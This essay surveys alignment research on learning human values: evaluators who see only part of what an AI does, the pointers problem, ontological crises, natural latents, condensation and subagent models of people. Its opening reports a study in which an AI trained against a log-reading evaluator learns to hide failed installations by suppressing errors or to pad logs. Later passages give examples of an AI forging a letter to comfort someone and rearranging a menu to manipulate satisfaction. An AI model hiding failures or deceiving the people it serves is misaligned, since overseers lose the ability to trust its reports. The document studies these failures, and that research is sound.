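They demonstrate both faults with an AI that installs software while a simulated evaluator reads only the log. In one version, the AI can suppress error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If she isn't suspicious enough, the AI learns through training to hide its failures. In another version, the log doesn't mention a program if the installation succeeded or if the AI skipped it. Training with an evaluator who is too suspicious of these omissions leads the AI to fill the log with details she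 doesn't want to read.

These faults would disappear if she knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. A woman who knew that her AI always forges a letter would learn nothing from receiving one, and her estimate would stay at 4. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

The engineer could instead take her beliefs into account when he interprets her feedback. If he knows her beliefs exactly, he can sometimes recover G up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. Small errors about her beliefs then cause only small errors in G. In other cases, no amount of feedback is enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, a reward of 6 for each produces the same feedback as a reward of 0 for installing openly and 12 for installing with errors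 suppressed. An engineer who infers the second pair of rewards will train the AI to suppress errors.

Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four small cases. The usual method failed to find the best behaviour in any of them, while the method that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because, according to their theory, the evaluator's feedback doesn't determine the reward in that case.

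Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features that the evaluator thinks are present. It cites an early experiment in which people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An engineer who knows what they believed can treat their approval as evidence that they like the robot grasping the ball.

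Let R_k be how much the evaluator likes feature k, let λ_k be how strongly the feature is really present, and let ε_k be how strongly she believes it is. Then

$$\text{feedback}=\sum_k \varepsilon_k R_k,\qquad \text{true value}=\sum_k \lambda_k R_k$$

The engineer infers R from the feedback and then applies it to the true features.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who scores computer code and misses a security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any of the code, the engineer can't tell from her scores how much she minds flaws, or even whether she likes them. Suppose the engineer then shows her code with a flaw she does notice, and she gives it −3. If she gives 5 to code that looks the same to her except that she sees no flaw in it, then a flaw is worth −8 to her. The engineer can now correct the score of the code with the hidden flaw from 5 to −3, even though the evaluator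 never noticed that flaw.

With this method, the AI would search for the missing friend. The woman's joy at the forged letter is evidence of how much she wants her friend to be well, but the letter does nothing to make her friend well.

But the engineer has to know both what she believes and what is true. Lang and Forré suggest taking the true features from the internal representations of a very capable AI model. For her beliefs, he might use the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. This substitute doesn't have to match her mind exactly, as long as it can represent everything she might value and believe. They call the imitation of her beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A model whose answers sound like those of someone who missed the flaw may still represent the flaw internally. Lang and Forré did no experiments,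 so we don't know whether the method would work on real people.

### Wants about things that don't exist

This method also assumes there is a fact about how strongly each feature is present. That assumption is reasonable when the feature is the friend's well-being, but Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

Suppose a man believes that his grandmother's ghost lives in his attic, and he wants her to be happy. An AI that fakes contented knocking sounds has failed him, just as the forger failed the woman, because he wants more than to believe that his grandmother is happy. The remedy in the woman's case was to aim at the fact itself rather than her belief about it. That isn't possible here, because the ghost's happiness is a variable in the man's model that corresponds to nothing outside it. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to talk about such values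 actually being satisfied, using the programmer's term for mistakes like asking for the square root of a word.

It seems clear that people want things to be so, not merely to seem so. But their wants are defined in terms of a world-model, which may include things that don't exist, such as ghosts. Ordinary wants raise a similar problem. Parents wanted healthy children long before anyone knew about quantum fields, and parents today don't want any particular configuration of those fields.

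If an AI serving the man plans with his world-model, its predictions may be wrong because that model contains a ghost. If it plans with a better model, without the ghost, his utility function is missing an input. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond" precisely enough for an AI to use.

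Wentworth thinks that many variables in people's world-models correspond to something in the world. For example, an alien with a very different world-model could still notice that examining one tree gives it information about others, so "tree" refers to a real pattern.

One reviewer of the post thought it left out the fact that people learn. Someone who can learn doesn't have a single fixed model, so her utility function must already apply to many possible worlds. The man's wants might then cover the possibility that there are no ghosts, though someone would have to explain how a single utility function applies to all these worlds.

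### Wants about the alternatives

People also care about things that never happen. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* gives the example of countries that don't launch nuclear weapons because they expect that their enemies would retaliate. These countries expect nobody to launch anything, so their behaviour depends on an event that they don't expect to happen. An AI that learned what people want only from what happens might decide that the missiles are useless, since nobody fires them, and scrap them to save money.

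In this example, the countries need counterfactuals in their world-models but not in their wants. Each could have an ordinary utility function over what actually happens and keep its missiles as a means to peace. Wentworth then describes cases where the want itself depends on the alternatives. He sometimes enjoys a meal less because he passed up something nearly as good, even though the meal was his first choice. People also often resent being forced into a choice they would have made anyway.

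The economist Amartya Sen studied wants of this kind. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he points out that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. He also worked on menu dependence, where someone's ranking of two options depends on what else is available.

For example, suppose a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. If her utility function assigns one number to each slice, the two choices require

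$$U(\text{small})>U(\text{medium})\quad\text{and}\quad U(\text{medium})>U(\text{small})$$

No function can satisfy both, though the guest isn't confused. She might be delighted if the host handed her the large slice, but an observer who uses the Boltzmann formula to explain her behaviour as random error might conclude that she dislikes large slices and hardly cares whether she gets the small or the medium one.

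The obvious repair is to describe outcomes more fully. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which here is the slice she ends up with, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how she came to have it. Taking the medium slice when a large one was available is then a different outcome from taking the medium slice when it was the largest, and the contradiction disappears.

But this repair works for any behaviour. Like the perfectly rational account of the dieter, it can assign 1 to whatever someone picks from each menu and 0 to everything else, so even a diner who always orders the dish that comes first in the alphabet maximises utility. It also counts a choice as a want when the person merely had to pick something. Sen notes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging.

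The repair also means an observer has to learn far more. For three slices, he needs three numbers if menus don't matter and twelve if they do. For twenty options, the figures are twenty and more than ten million. He can't learn all of these numbers from the guest's choices at the table, because each choice compares only options on the same menu. She could choose between two parties that serve different cakes, but those parties would form another menu, which the repair would also have to include.

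The repair is useful only if the observer limits how menus can matter. Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the guest, and embarrassment subtracts 1.5 if she takes the largest one available. She takes the small slice from the first menu, because it is worth 1 and the medium slice only 0.5. She takes the medium slice from the second menu, because it is worth 2, the large one 1.5 and the small one 1. If the host hands her the large slice, she gets the full 3. These four numbers explain all her choices, but the observer had to guess that embarrassment was why she avoided the largest slice.

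The same reversal can have a different explanation. A diner might order salad when the menu offers only salad and steak, but steak when it also offers oysters, because oysters suggest that the kitchen is good. Her utility function over meals is ordinary, but the cook's skill is a latent variable and the menu is evidence about it. If the AI tells her that the cook is excellent, she will order the steak even without oysters on the menu, whereas no information about the cake will make the guest take the largest slice.

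An AI that understands that a person cares about which options are on the menu also has a reason to change the menu. Suppose a woman's favourite dish is worth 10 to her, minus half the value of the best dish she passed up, or minus 5 if she had no alternative.

| Menu | What her favourite dish is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Her favourite and a dish worth 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Her favourite only | 10 − 5 = 5 |
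| Her favourite and a bowl of cold porridge worth 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The AI gets the best result by removing the dish worth 8 and adding the porridge. This seems unlikely to give her what she wanted from having a choice. Wentworth asks what "having a choice" means in the sense that matters to people, and how to define it in physical terms. He doesn't offer an answer, but he thinks we need one if we want an AI to let people choose instead of forcing them to do what is best for them.

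### Whether she could have chosen otherwise

For a dualistic agent, the model specifies the options. Alexei, for example, has whatever options his controller gives him. We have no similar list for a woman in a restaurant.

Suppose an option is anything she has some chance of choosing, and the AI predicts her perfectly and knows that she will order risotto. The soup and the porridge then have probability zero, so every menu gives her exactly one option, and the AI could lock up all the other food without taking any options away from her. It also couldn't work out how much she would have liked the soup by conditioning on her ordering it, because it would have to divide by zero, as in the case of the $5 and $10 bills.

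The "do" in the expected utility formula avoids this division. To evaluate do(soup), we cut the arrows from the causes of her order to the order itself, set the order to soup, and work out the effects. Wentworth considers this mathematics of causality a successful formal account of our intuitions about counterfactuals.

However, nothing in her brain corresponds to the cut. Her order results from her hunger, her memories and what the waiter recommended, so if physics is deterministic, a world in which she orders soup must already differ from ours before she speaks. If the difference is a stray signal in the nerves that control her mouth, she orders the soup without choosing it. If she instead felt like soup, we are imagining a woman with different wants, and how much that woman enjoys the soup is weak evidence of whether the real one had a good alternative.

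We could say instead that soup is an option if she would get it by asking for it. This definition works even if her behaviour is completely predictable, and it correctly excludes soup that the AI has locked up. But suppose the AI leaves the soup in the kitchen and drugs her so that she can't bring herself to ask for it. She would still get it if she asked, so the definition counts it as an option.

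We could also require that her order respond to reasons, so that, for example, she would have ordered the soup if she had learned that the risotto contained something she was allergic to. This resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents. It rules out an order caused by a drug strong enough to override such reasons, but not one caused by an AI that talks her out of the soup with carefully selected facts. To rule out the AI's influence without ruling out a helpful waiter's, we would again need to know which influences leave her choice her own.

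She may also mean something stronger by "a choice", namely that she could have ordered the soup even with her brain and circumstances exactly as they were. If physics rules this out, or allows it only through random noise, then nothing in the world matches her idea of a choice, just as nothing matches the man's idea of a ghost. An AI might conclude that it can't give her what she wants, and so order the risotto for her. Most people would probably object, and would want the AI to look for whatever comes closest to what they meant.

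## Carrying a person's wants into a better model of the world

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans have to do what the ants want as the ants understand it, so they build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears. Then a fungus breaks out. In one version, the humans understand infectious disease but may take only actions that an ant could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another version, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if ants understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed.

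The ants stand for us, and the humans stand for a superintelligent AI. Less capable systems face the same dilemma, which Wentworth raised about ghosts in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI that plans with a person's own world-model predicts badly, but the things she cares about may be undefined in a better model.

People sometimes carry their wants into a new model of the world without noticing. A woman who wants a solid table to hold her plates still wants one after she learns that physics describes tables as quantum fields. But she never wrote down a rule for recognising solid tables among quantum fields, and an AI that planned in terms of those fields would need one.

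An engineer could avoid the problem by defining the AI's goal over its raw inputs, as in AIXI, since those stay the same whatever the AI comes to believe. But that would give the AI a reason to use the delusion box, so researchers have looked for ways to carry the original want into the AI's new model.

### Matching the old model to the new one

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of things and properties that its world-model says exist. The agent has an ontological crisis if its goal is no longer well defined in the new ontology. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If we give it a quantum model that contains no atoms, it can't work out which states of the room are good.

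De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. It has to run in this direction because the agent will be planning with new states, while its utility function U₀ accepts only old ones. The map may be uncertain, so φ(s′ | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s′. The utility of a new state is then

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

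To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match after translation. A computer starts from random maps and improves them step by step.

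In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best pair of maps between the two models, out of ten runs, matched each end and the position next to it to their old counterparts. The new middle position corresponded to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about a half. In the new model, the right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other position has a utility of 0, as we would expect.

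If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give the second position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The 0.5 is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't follow from the agent's original goal. An agent who wanted the second position because it has a window, for example, would give the middle position a utility of 0.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also covers only models with a finite number of states, and it assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same.

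The method also considers only the structure of the two models and ignores what the states are called. The man who believes that his grandmother's ghost lives in his attic thinks she knocks softly when she is happy and bangs when she isn't, and that walking around up there usually calms her. In the AI's model, the noises come from heating pipes, which bang when they have air in them, and footsteps in the attic shake the air loose as often as the man expects them to calm the ghost. The two models have the same structure, so the method matches "no air in the pipes" to "grandmother is happy", and the AI serves the man by bleeding his radiators. He may be pleased with the quiet, but he wanted to do something for his grandmother.

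### A loose model that every theory must fit

Vanessa Kosoy, the reviewer who objected that Wentworth's post left out learning, also sketched how a single utility function could apply to many possible worlds. In her proposal, a person has a fixed ontological model and learns by weighing a set of hypotheses against each other. The ontological model has a set of states S_ont and a reward r for each state. It is deliberately vague, and often gives a range of probabilities where an ordinary model would give a single figure.

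Each hypothesis is a more detailed model with its own set of states S. It comes with an interpretation map ι, which assigns each of its states to a state of the ontological model. The hypothesis has to start in a state that corresponds to the ontological model's starting state, and its predictions have to stay within the ranges that the ontological model allows. The reward for a detailed state is the reward for the state it corresponds to, written r∘ι:

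$$S\;\xrightarrow{\;\iota\;}\;S_{\text{ont}}\;\xrightarrow{\;r\;}\;\mathbb{R}$$

De Blanc also composes a utility function with a map, but his agent has to find the map after its old model has failed. In Kosoy's proposal, the person can hold only hypotheses that come with an interpretation, so she can say how good the world is according to any hypothesis she comes to believe.

Suppose a father wants his daughter to be well. His ontological model has two states, well and ill, which he values at 1 and 0, and it specifies roughly how often a child in each state has a fever. A germ theory describes her by how many bacteria she carries. It predicts a fever on 1% of days if she has none, 30% if she has a few and 80% if she has many. Having no bacteria must then correspond to being well and having many to being ill, but what having a few corresponds to depends on how loosely his model specifies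 the fever rates.

| Fever on a well child's days | Fever on an ill child's days | What "a few bacteria" means |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40% | At least 50% | Well |
| At most 10% | At least 50% | Neither, so he can't believe the germ theory |
| At most 40% | At least 20% | Well on one hypothesis, ill on another |

With the tight ranges in the second row, the father can never accept a theory that may well be true. With the loose ranges in the last row, he has two hypotheses that predict exactly the same fevers, but his daughter needs help under only one of them. He can't use any observation to tell which is true, so his choice depends on how likely he thought each one was initially. Kosoy lists this kind of ambiguity among the questions her sketch leaves open.

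The fixed model can also hold a person back. In one of Conitzer's stories, humans treat the Ant Hill as a sacred concept that nobody may modify. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants from disease and meteorites, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages. But they can't offer the ants a home on another planet, even if the ants would have liked one, because its ant hills would have to be slightly different. In the ghost example, if the man's ontological model has a state with no ghost, r already gives the value of that state. Otherwise, the AI has to treat something else in the house as his grandmother.

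An AI that takes over the person's wants in this way needs her hypotheses and her initial confidence in each of them too. It then isn't obvious how the AI could do better than she does, if she already acts sensibly on her own beliefs. Kosoy's answer is that the AI has different ways of observing and acting, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses. (She has since built a full definition of a user's goals on related ideas.)

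### Natural latents

De Blanc and Kosoy each need a map between models and can't guarantee that a good one exists. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of mind in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts, offers some hope that one usually does. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Few people work on the theory. A 2025 review of AI safety research, in its entry on *Natural abstractions*, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

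Wentworth and Lorell ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of everything that could happen in those parts, but may explain it with completely different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other:

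$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

A Markov blanket separates a person from her environment in the same sense. The redundancy condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X₁. In practice, both conditions hold only approximately.

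Suppose that Bob's latent variables also account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her Λ is a function of Bob's latent variables, whatever they are, if and only if Λ is natural. If Λ is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is part of the information they share. Bob's variables capture all of that shared information, so they determine Λ too. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once he knows X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine Λ, and by the same argument so must X₂.

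They illustrate the central step with a coin. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she knew the bias, she could learn nothing about one batch from the other, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. The majority side comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, because the two batches nearly always have the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit before seeing any flips. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the about 6% of coins whose bias is within 0.03 of a half.

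The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. So if Alice thinks only in terms of "a heads coin" and "a tails coin", and Bob only in terms of exact biases, Bob can still work out what she means. The majority side isn't a natural latent itself, though. If all we know is that heads came up more often, the bias could be anything above a half, and the exact count in one batch would still help us predict the other.

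Temperature is a better example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common. If the quantum model of De Blanc's agent makes the same predictions about two distant regions and explains how they are related, it must determine the temperature, at least approximately. The agent can therefore keep its goal even though its new model has no atoms.

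This is the strongest result among the proposals, but it requires the two models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, whereas the dilemma arose because the AI's predictions are better than the person's. Alice and Bob can disagree about other parts of the world, so the theorem still covers the many everyday matters that people already predict well. It doesn't cover the fungus, because the ants have no useful predictions about it.

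Natural latents also don't always exist. A brother's height tells us something about his sister's, since they share parents, but neither height is enough to work out what they inherited in common. Many of the hidden facts that people care about are like this. The mother wants her son to be happy at his new school, but if he can hide his unhappiness, his face doesn't determine how happy he is, so his happiness fails the redundancy condition. We could choose other variables, such as his brain activity on Monday and on Tuesday, but the mother has no predictions about those for the AI to agree with.

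When a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees that the AI's model determines it. But someone still has to find out which of the person's words refer to it, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed another theory of shared concepts, which Abram Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025). Imagine an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks and label each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor has asked all her questions, a clerk fetches every notebook labeled with at least one of them. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

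Suppose that fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 50 pages of their own, and both need the same 30 pages on differential equations.

| Notebooks | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 130 | 130 |
| One per subject, repeating the equations | 80 | 160 |
| One per subject, and a separate one for the equations | 80 | 130 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary data compression minimizes the length of the whole library, but the result may be unusable until all of it is unpacked. Eisenstat's scoring gives a better score to a library that keeps common material in one place, which is roughly what a useful concept does.

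In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and their length is the amount of information they contain. For flips of a biased coin, the notebook with every label contains the bias, and each of the others contains the remaining details of a single flip. A condensation is perfect if a clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond. The agreement between natural latents is a special case in which a single notebook contains all the shared information.

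An AI and a person who both organise their knowledge well could therefore translate whole systems of concepts, including concepts that apply to only some of the questions. But *Condensation* notes that some sets of questions have no condensation close to perfect. In a perfect one, each answer alone must also be enough to work out every notebook it draws on, and a single coin flip doesn't reveal the coin's bias. The boy's brave face presents much the same obstacle. The theory also ignores how much computation the clerks must do.

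The questions also need a source. One reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because what stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have in common is that one person can sit on them. A mind that never asks where a human could sit has no use for that concept. An engineer could use the questions people ask, but that would be a choice about people's interests, and the mathematics wouldn't determine it.

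### Money, marriage, consciousness and ghosts

*A Test Suite for Concepts* objects that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and rarely discuss anything like friendship or loyalty. It proposes test cases ranging from balls, oranges and a volume of gas, through dogs in general and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness. It leaves the mathematics for later, but we can roughly apply the two conditions for a natural latent to the harder cases.

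The concept of money carries over surprisingly well into a better model of the world. A banknote is money only because people accept it, so a physical description of the paper wouldn't identify it as money. But we can learn a town's currency by watching which notes either of two shops accepts, and once we know the currency, we can learn little more about one shop from the other. An AI needs some variable to explain why the shops agree, and that variable will determine the currency.

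Legal marriage passes in the same way, because the public register and the couple's tax returns both show it. Monogamy is harder, because someone who wants a faithful husband wants him to be faithful everywhere, and his behavior at home needn't reveal his behavior elsewhere. An AI that looked for the nearest natural latent might choose the entry in the register, which is much easier to protect than the marriage.

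With consciousness, we can't even be sure which observations to use. Suppose a woman wants her father to feel nothing during an operation. His silence and stillness both indicate that the anaesthetic is working, and a natural latent over the two might be something like "able to respond". But a drug that only paralysed him would produce both. Two models could make the same predictions about everything anyone will observe in the operating theatre but differ on whether he is in pain, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

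Ghosts have no counterpart in a better model of the world, but an AI might still find a natural latent related to them. Two villagers who have never met may describe what ghosts want similarly because they grew up with the same tradition, and that tradition could be a natural latent over what they say. But the man in the attic wants his grandmother to be happy and has no particular feelings about folklore.

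Some concepts may also contain a judgment. A reader of the test suite suggested honesty as an example, and asked whether a person who puts out poisoned bait for ants is being dishonest with them. We hesitate to call this dishonest, perhaps because we don't count ants as creatures we communicate with, and the reader worried that a superintelligent AI might regard us the same way. Another reader thought that whether people call an act dishonest depends partly on whether they approve of it, so a justified ambush in wartime hardly counts. If so, an AI can't translate "honesty" without also learning what people approve of.

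### Letting the person choose the translation

Demski thinks that looking for the most faithful translation is close to the right approach, but not quite right. How to carry a person's wants into a new model is itself something she has wants about. In his own post on *The Pointers Problem*, he changes the ghost example to show this. Suppose that nearly everyone you know tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and that this is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three ways you might react:

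- You drop the explanations and keep the values, so you still think that lying is wrong.
- You drop every value that you explained by ghosts. You still enjoy pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer care much about truth, family or hard work.
- You try to work out which values you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted, and keep only the former.

All three start from the same old model and the same new one, so an AI can't choose among them by comparing the models. It could predict your reaction, but you might not trust that reaction. You might want time to think, or help from someone wiser. De Blanc's method would still return a translation, while Demski wants an AI that recognises when it has no good one.

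He also asks what the person could reasonably want from an AI whose concepts differ from hers. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, rather than a single hidden condition. Suppose people can think of it only as a single condition and want to get rid of it, while an AI understands the separate symptoms but has no concept of depression. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that it has cured them, and if it adopted their cruder model, it would be bad at treating them.

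Demski answers that these people can judge how well the AI tracks what they care about, even without understanding how it does so. For example, most of us would trust an outstanding psychiatrist over ourselves to say how depressed someone is. The person has to believe that the AI's estimates track the truth. If the AI only had to agree with her own estimates, it could succeed by fooling her. Demski concludes that an AI should serve people's values using models that people believe track the things they care about.

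In the comments on Wentworth's post, Demski gave a further reason to start from her beliefs. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't, its plans may be terrible for her even if it has her utility function right. If she does trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from her beliefs will trust it too, so she loses nothing. Demski means that the AI should form beliefs in the way people would endorse on reflection, not copy their actual beliefs, which are often a mess.

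Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle concepts like ghosts, and that a fully satisfactory solution needs some account of how people would want to handle them. But he expected that a general method for matching concepts could exist, and that it would return an error when it found no match. If natural abstractions work as he thinks, such errors should be rare.

Another reader doubted that Demski's case is much of a threat, because usually only a few of a person's motives depend on ghosts. When she stops believing in ghosts, her other motives, such as protecting her family, will still guide her. This seems right for most people, and it makes the first of the three reactions the normal one. But it doesn't help someone whose reasons all depended on ghosts, and Demski chose his example to be about such a person. A third reader noted that people who light incense for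 ghosts may also do it to fit in or because they like the smell. Some of these motives may still be worth serving if there are no ghosts, but deciding which ones again requires interpretation.

Wentworth and Demski seem to me to disagree mainly about how often the AI will have to ask. But the heating pipes example suggests that an AI should sometimes ask even when it has found a perfect match, because the man would reject that match as soon as someone explained it to him. He can reject it because he understands what pipes are. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans farm anteaters on a vast scale and release them next to the ant colonies for the satisfaction of killing them. The ants, unlike the man, couldn't understand the explanation if someone tried to tell them about anteater farms, so they can't judge whether the humans' model tracks what they care about. The Council gave up asking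 them long ago and interprets their behaviour instead, and Conitzer doubts that the question of what they would want has a meaningful answer.

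## Conflict within a person and change over time

Translating a person's wants into a better model of the world, even perfectly, requires a single set of wants to translate, and many people don't seem to have one. When a man plays a clicker game until two in the morning, part of him wants points and another part wants sleep. The two parts might still disagree even if he thought about his evening for a week, so he isn't like a chess player who loses her queen because she missed something.

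Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against one's own judgment of what would be best. It creates a gap between stated and revealed preferences. For example, a man may tell an engineer at noon that he wants to be asleep by eleven, but if the engineer watches him at midnight, he seems to want to stay up for a game.

If the engineer always believes what people say, he gives authority to the part of the man that talks, which may care mostly about making a good impression. If he always believes what people do, he gives authority to the part that controls the man's actions. Neither rule matches our judgments in every case. Most of us trust the man's words over his game-playing. But if a medical student says he wants to be a doctor like his parents and spends every free hour painting, many of us would take the painting as better evidence of what he wants.

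### A committee in which every part has a veto

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that someone with conflicting parts can still choose consistently. The usual argument for having a utility function is that people without one are vulnerable to a money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she is back where she started with less money. Wentworth replies that a group of utility maximisers can avoid this without a utility function of its own if it acts only when no member objects.

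Suppose the man has three possible plans for the evening, and his two parts value them as follows.

| Plan | Game part | Sleep part |
|---|---|---|
| Play until midnight for free | 3 | 1 |
| Go to bed at ten | 1 | 3 |
| Play until midnight and pay £5 | 2 | 0 |

He swaps one plan for another only if neither part of him ends up worse off. He will therefore swap the paid game for the free one, but he won't swap an early night for either game, or either game for an early night. His preferences are incomplete, and no utility function fits them. If he were indifferent between the early night and each of the games, all three plans would have the same utility, yet he prefers the free game to the paid one.

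Suppose a trickster finds him with the free game, offers him an early night instead, and then offers the paid game in exchange for the early night. Someone who treated the missing preferences as indifference might accept both offers and end up playing the same game with £5 less. The committee turns down the first offer because it would lower the game part's utility. It never accepts a swap that lowers either part's utility, so no series of swaps can leave the man with something that either part likes less than what he had.

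Wentworth also argues that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options, even preferences that depend on the past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences are consistent if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states.

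This result describes choices and doesn't show that a person's brain contains the committee members, though Wentworth suspects it does. If an AI could read someone's wants from a complete scan of their brain's wiring, he would bet on it finding several optimisers that negotiate with each other rather than just one.

The committee model explains some weakness of will. Once the man is playing, he can't stop without the game part's consent. But the model doesn't explain why he gets out of bed at midnight for one more round, since the sleep part should have vetoed that. One reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested that in people who often show weakness of will, groups of subagents fight for control. Another thought that only parts strong enough to block a decision have a veto. If so, an AI can infer from the man's behaviour which part was stronger that night, but that is a poor guide to which part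 it should help.

### A bargain between the parts

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew part of his argument after another researcher convinced him that such a committee would gain by completing its preferences. Suppose the man starts with the paid game. Someone offers to swap it for an early night, and would then swap the early night for the free game. The game part vetoes the first swap, so he keeps the paid game, although both parts prefer the free one. If the game part had agreed beforehand to give up its veto on the first swap, and the sleep part its veto on the second, each part would have gained 1.

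The bargain is unfair if one offer comes up much more often than the other, but the parts can correct for this by giving up a veto only with a certain probability. Suppose the man will have 100 chances in a year to swap a paid game for an early night, and 50 chances on other evenings to swap an early night for a free game. The sleep part gives up its veto, and the parts toss a coin to decide whether the game part does too. On average, 50 paid games become early nights and 50 early nights become free games. Both parts expect to gain, because he gets as many early nights as before and 50 paid games have in effect become free ones.

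According to *Why Not Subagents?*, the parts have a reason to keep making such bargains until no remaining bargain would help them all, and by then the man's choices fit a utility function. The argument, which isn't meant to be rigorous, assumes that the parts expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they bargain but not when they trade.

One commenter thought this last assumption was a serious weakness. If the man can see both offers coming, he can accept the early night because it leads to the free game, and his preferences can stay incomplete. If he can't see them coming, he doesn't know he is missing anything, so he has no reason to bargain. Another commenter pointed out that some choices are irreversible, so the parts can't count on a later swap to compensate for them.

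A person also has no court to enforce a bargain between parts of themselves. The part that wants to play a game may benefit from the agreement over the year and still break it at midnight. An AI could enforce the agreement by locking the game, but it would first need to know that both parts had agreed, and it may hear from only one of them.

### People as coalitions

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, proposes thinking of an agent as a coalition of parts that cooperate and compete, each made up of smaller parts, which he calls coalitional agency. He doubts that the parts would want to merge into a single utility maximiser. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under plausible assumptions, the merged agent must maximise a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. If the man has eight hours to divide and each part simply wants as many as possible, the merged agent gives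 all eight to the part with more weight. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to how he divides them.

A commenter replied that this problem goes away if each extra hour is worth less than the last. For example, if each part's utility is the square root of its hours, equal weights give each part four hours. Ngo agreed, but thought a weighted sum would still encourage the parts to deceive each other while they bargained over the weights. He would rather the parts agree on a procedure that rewards honesty, like the one children use to share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses.

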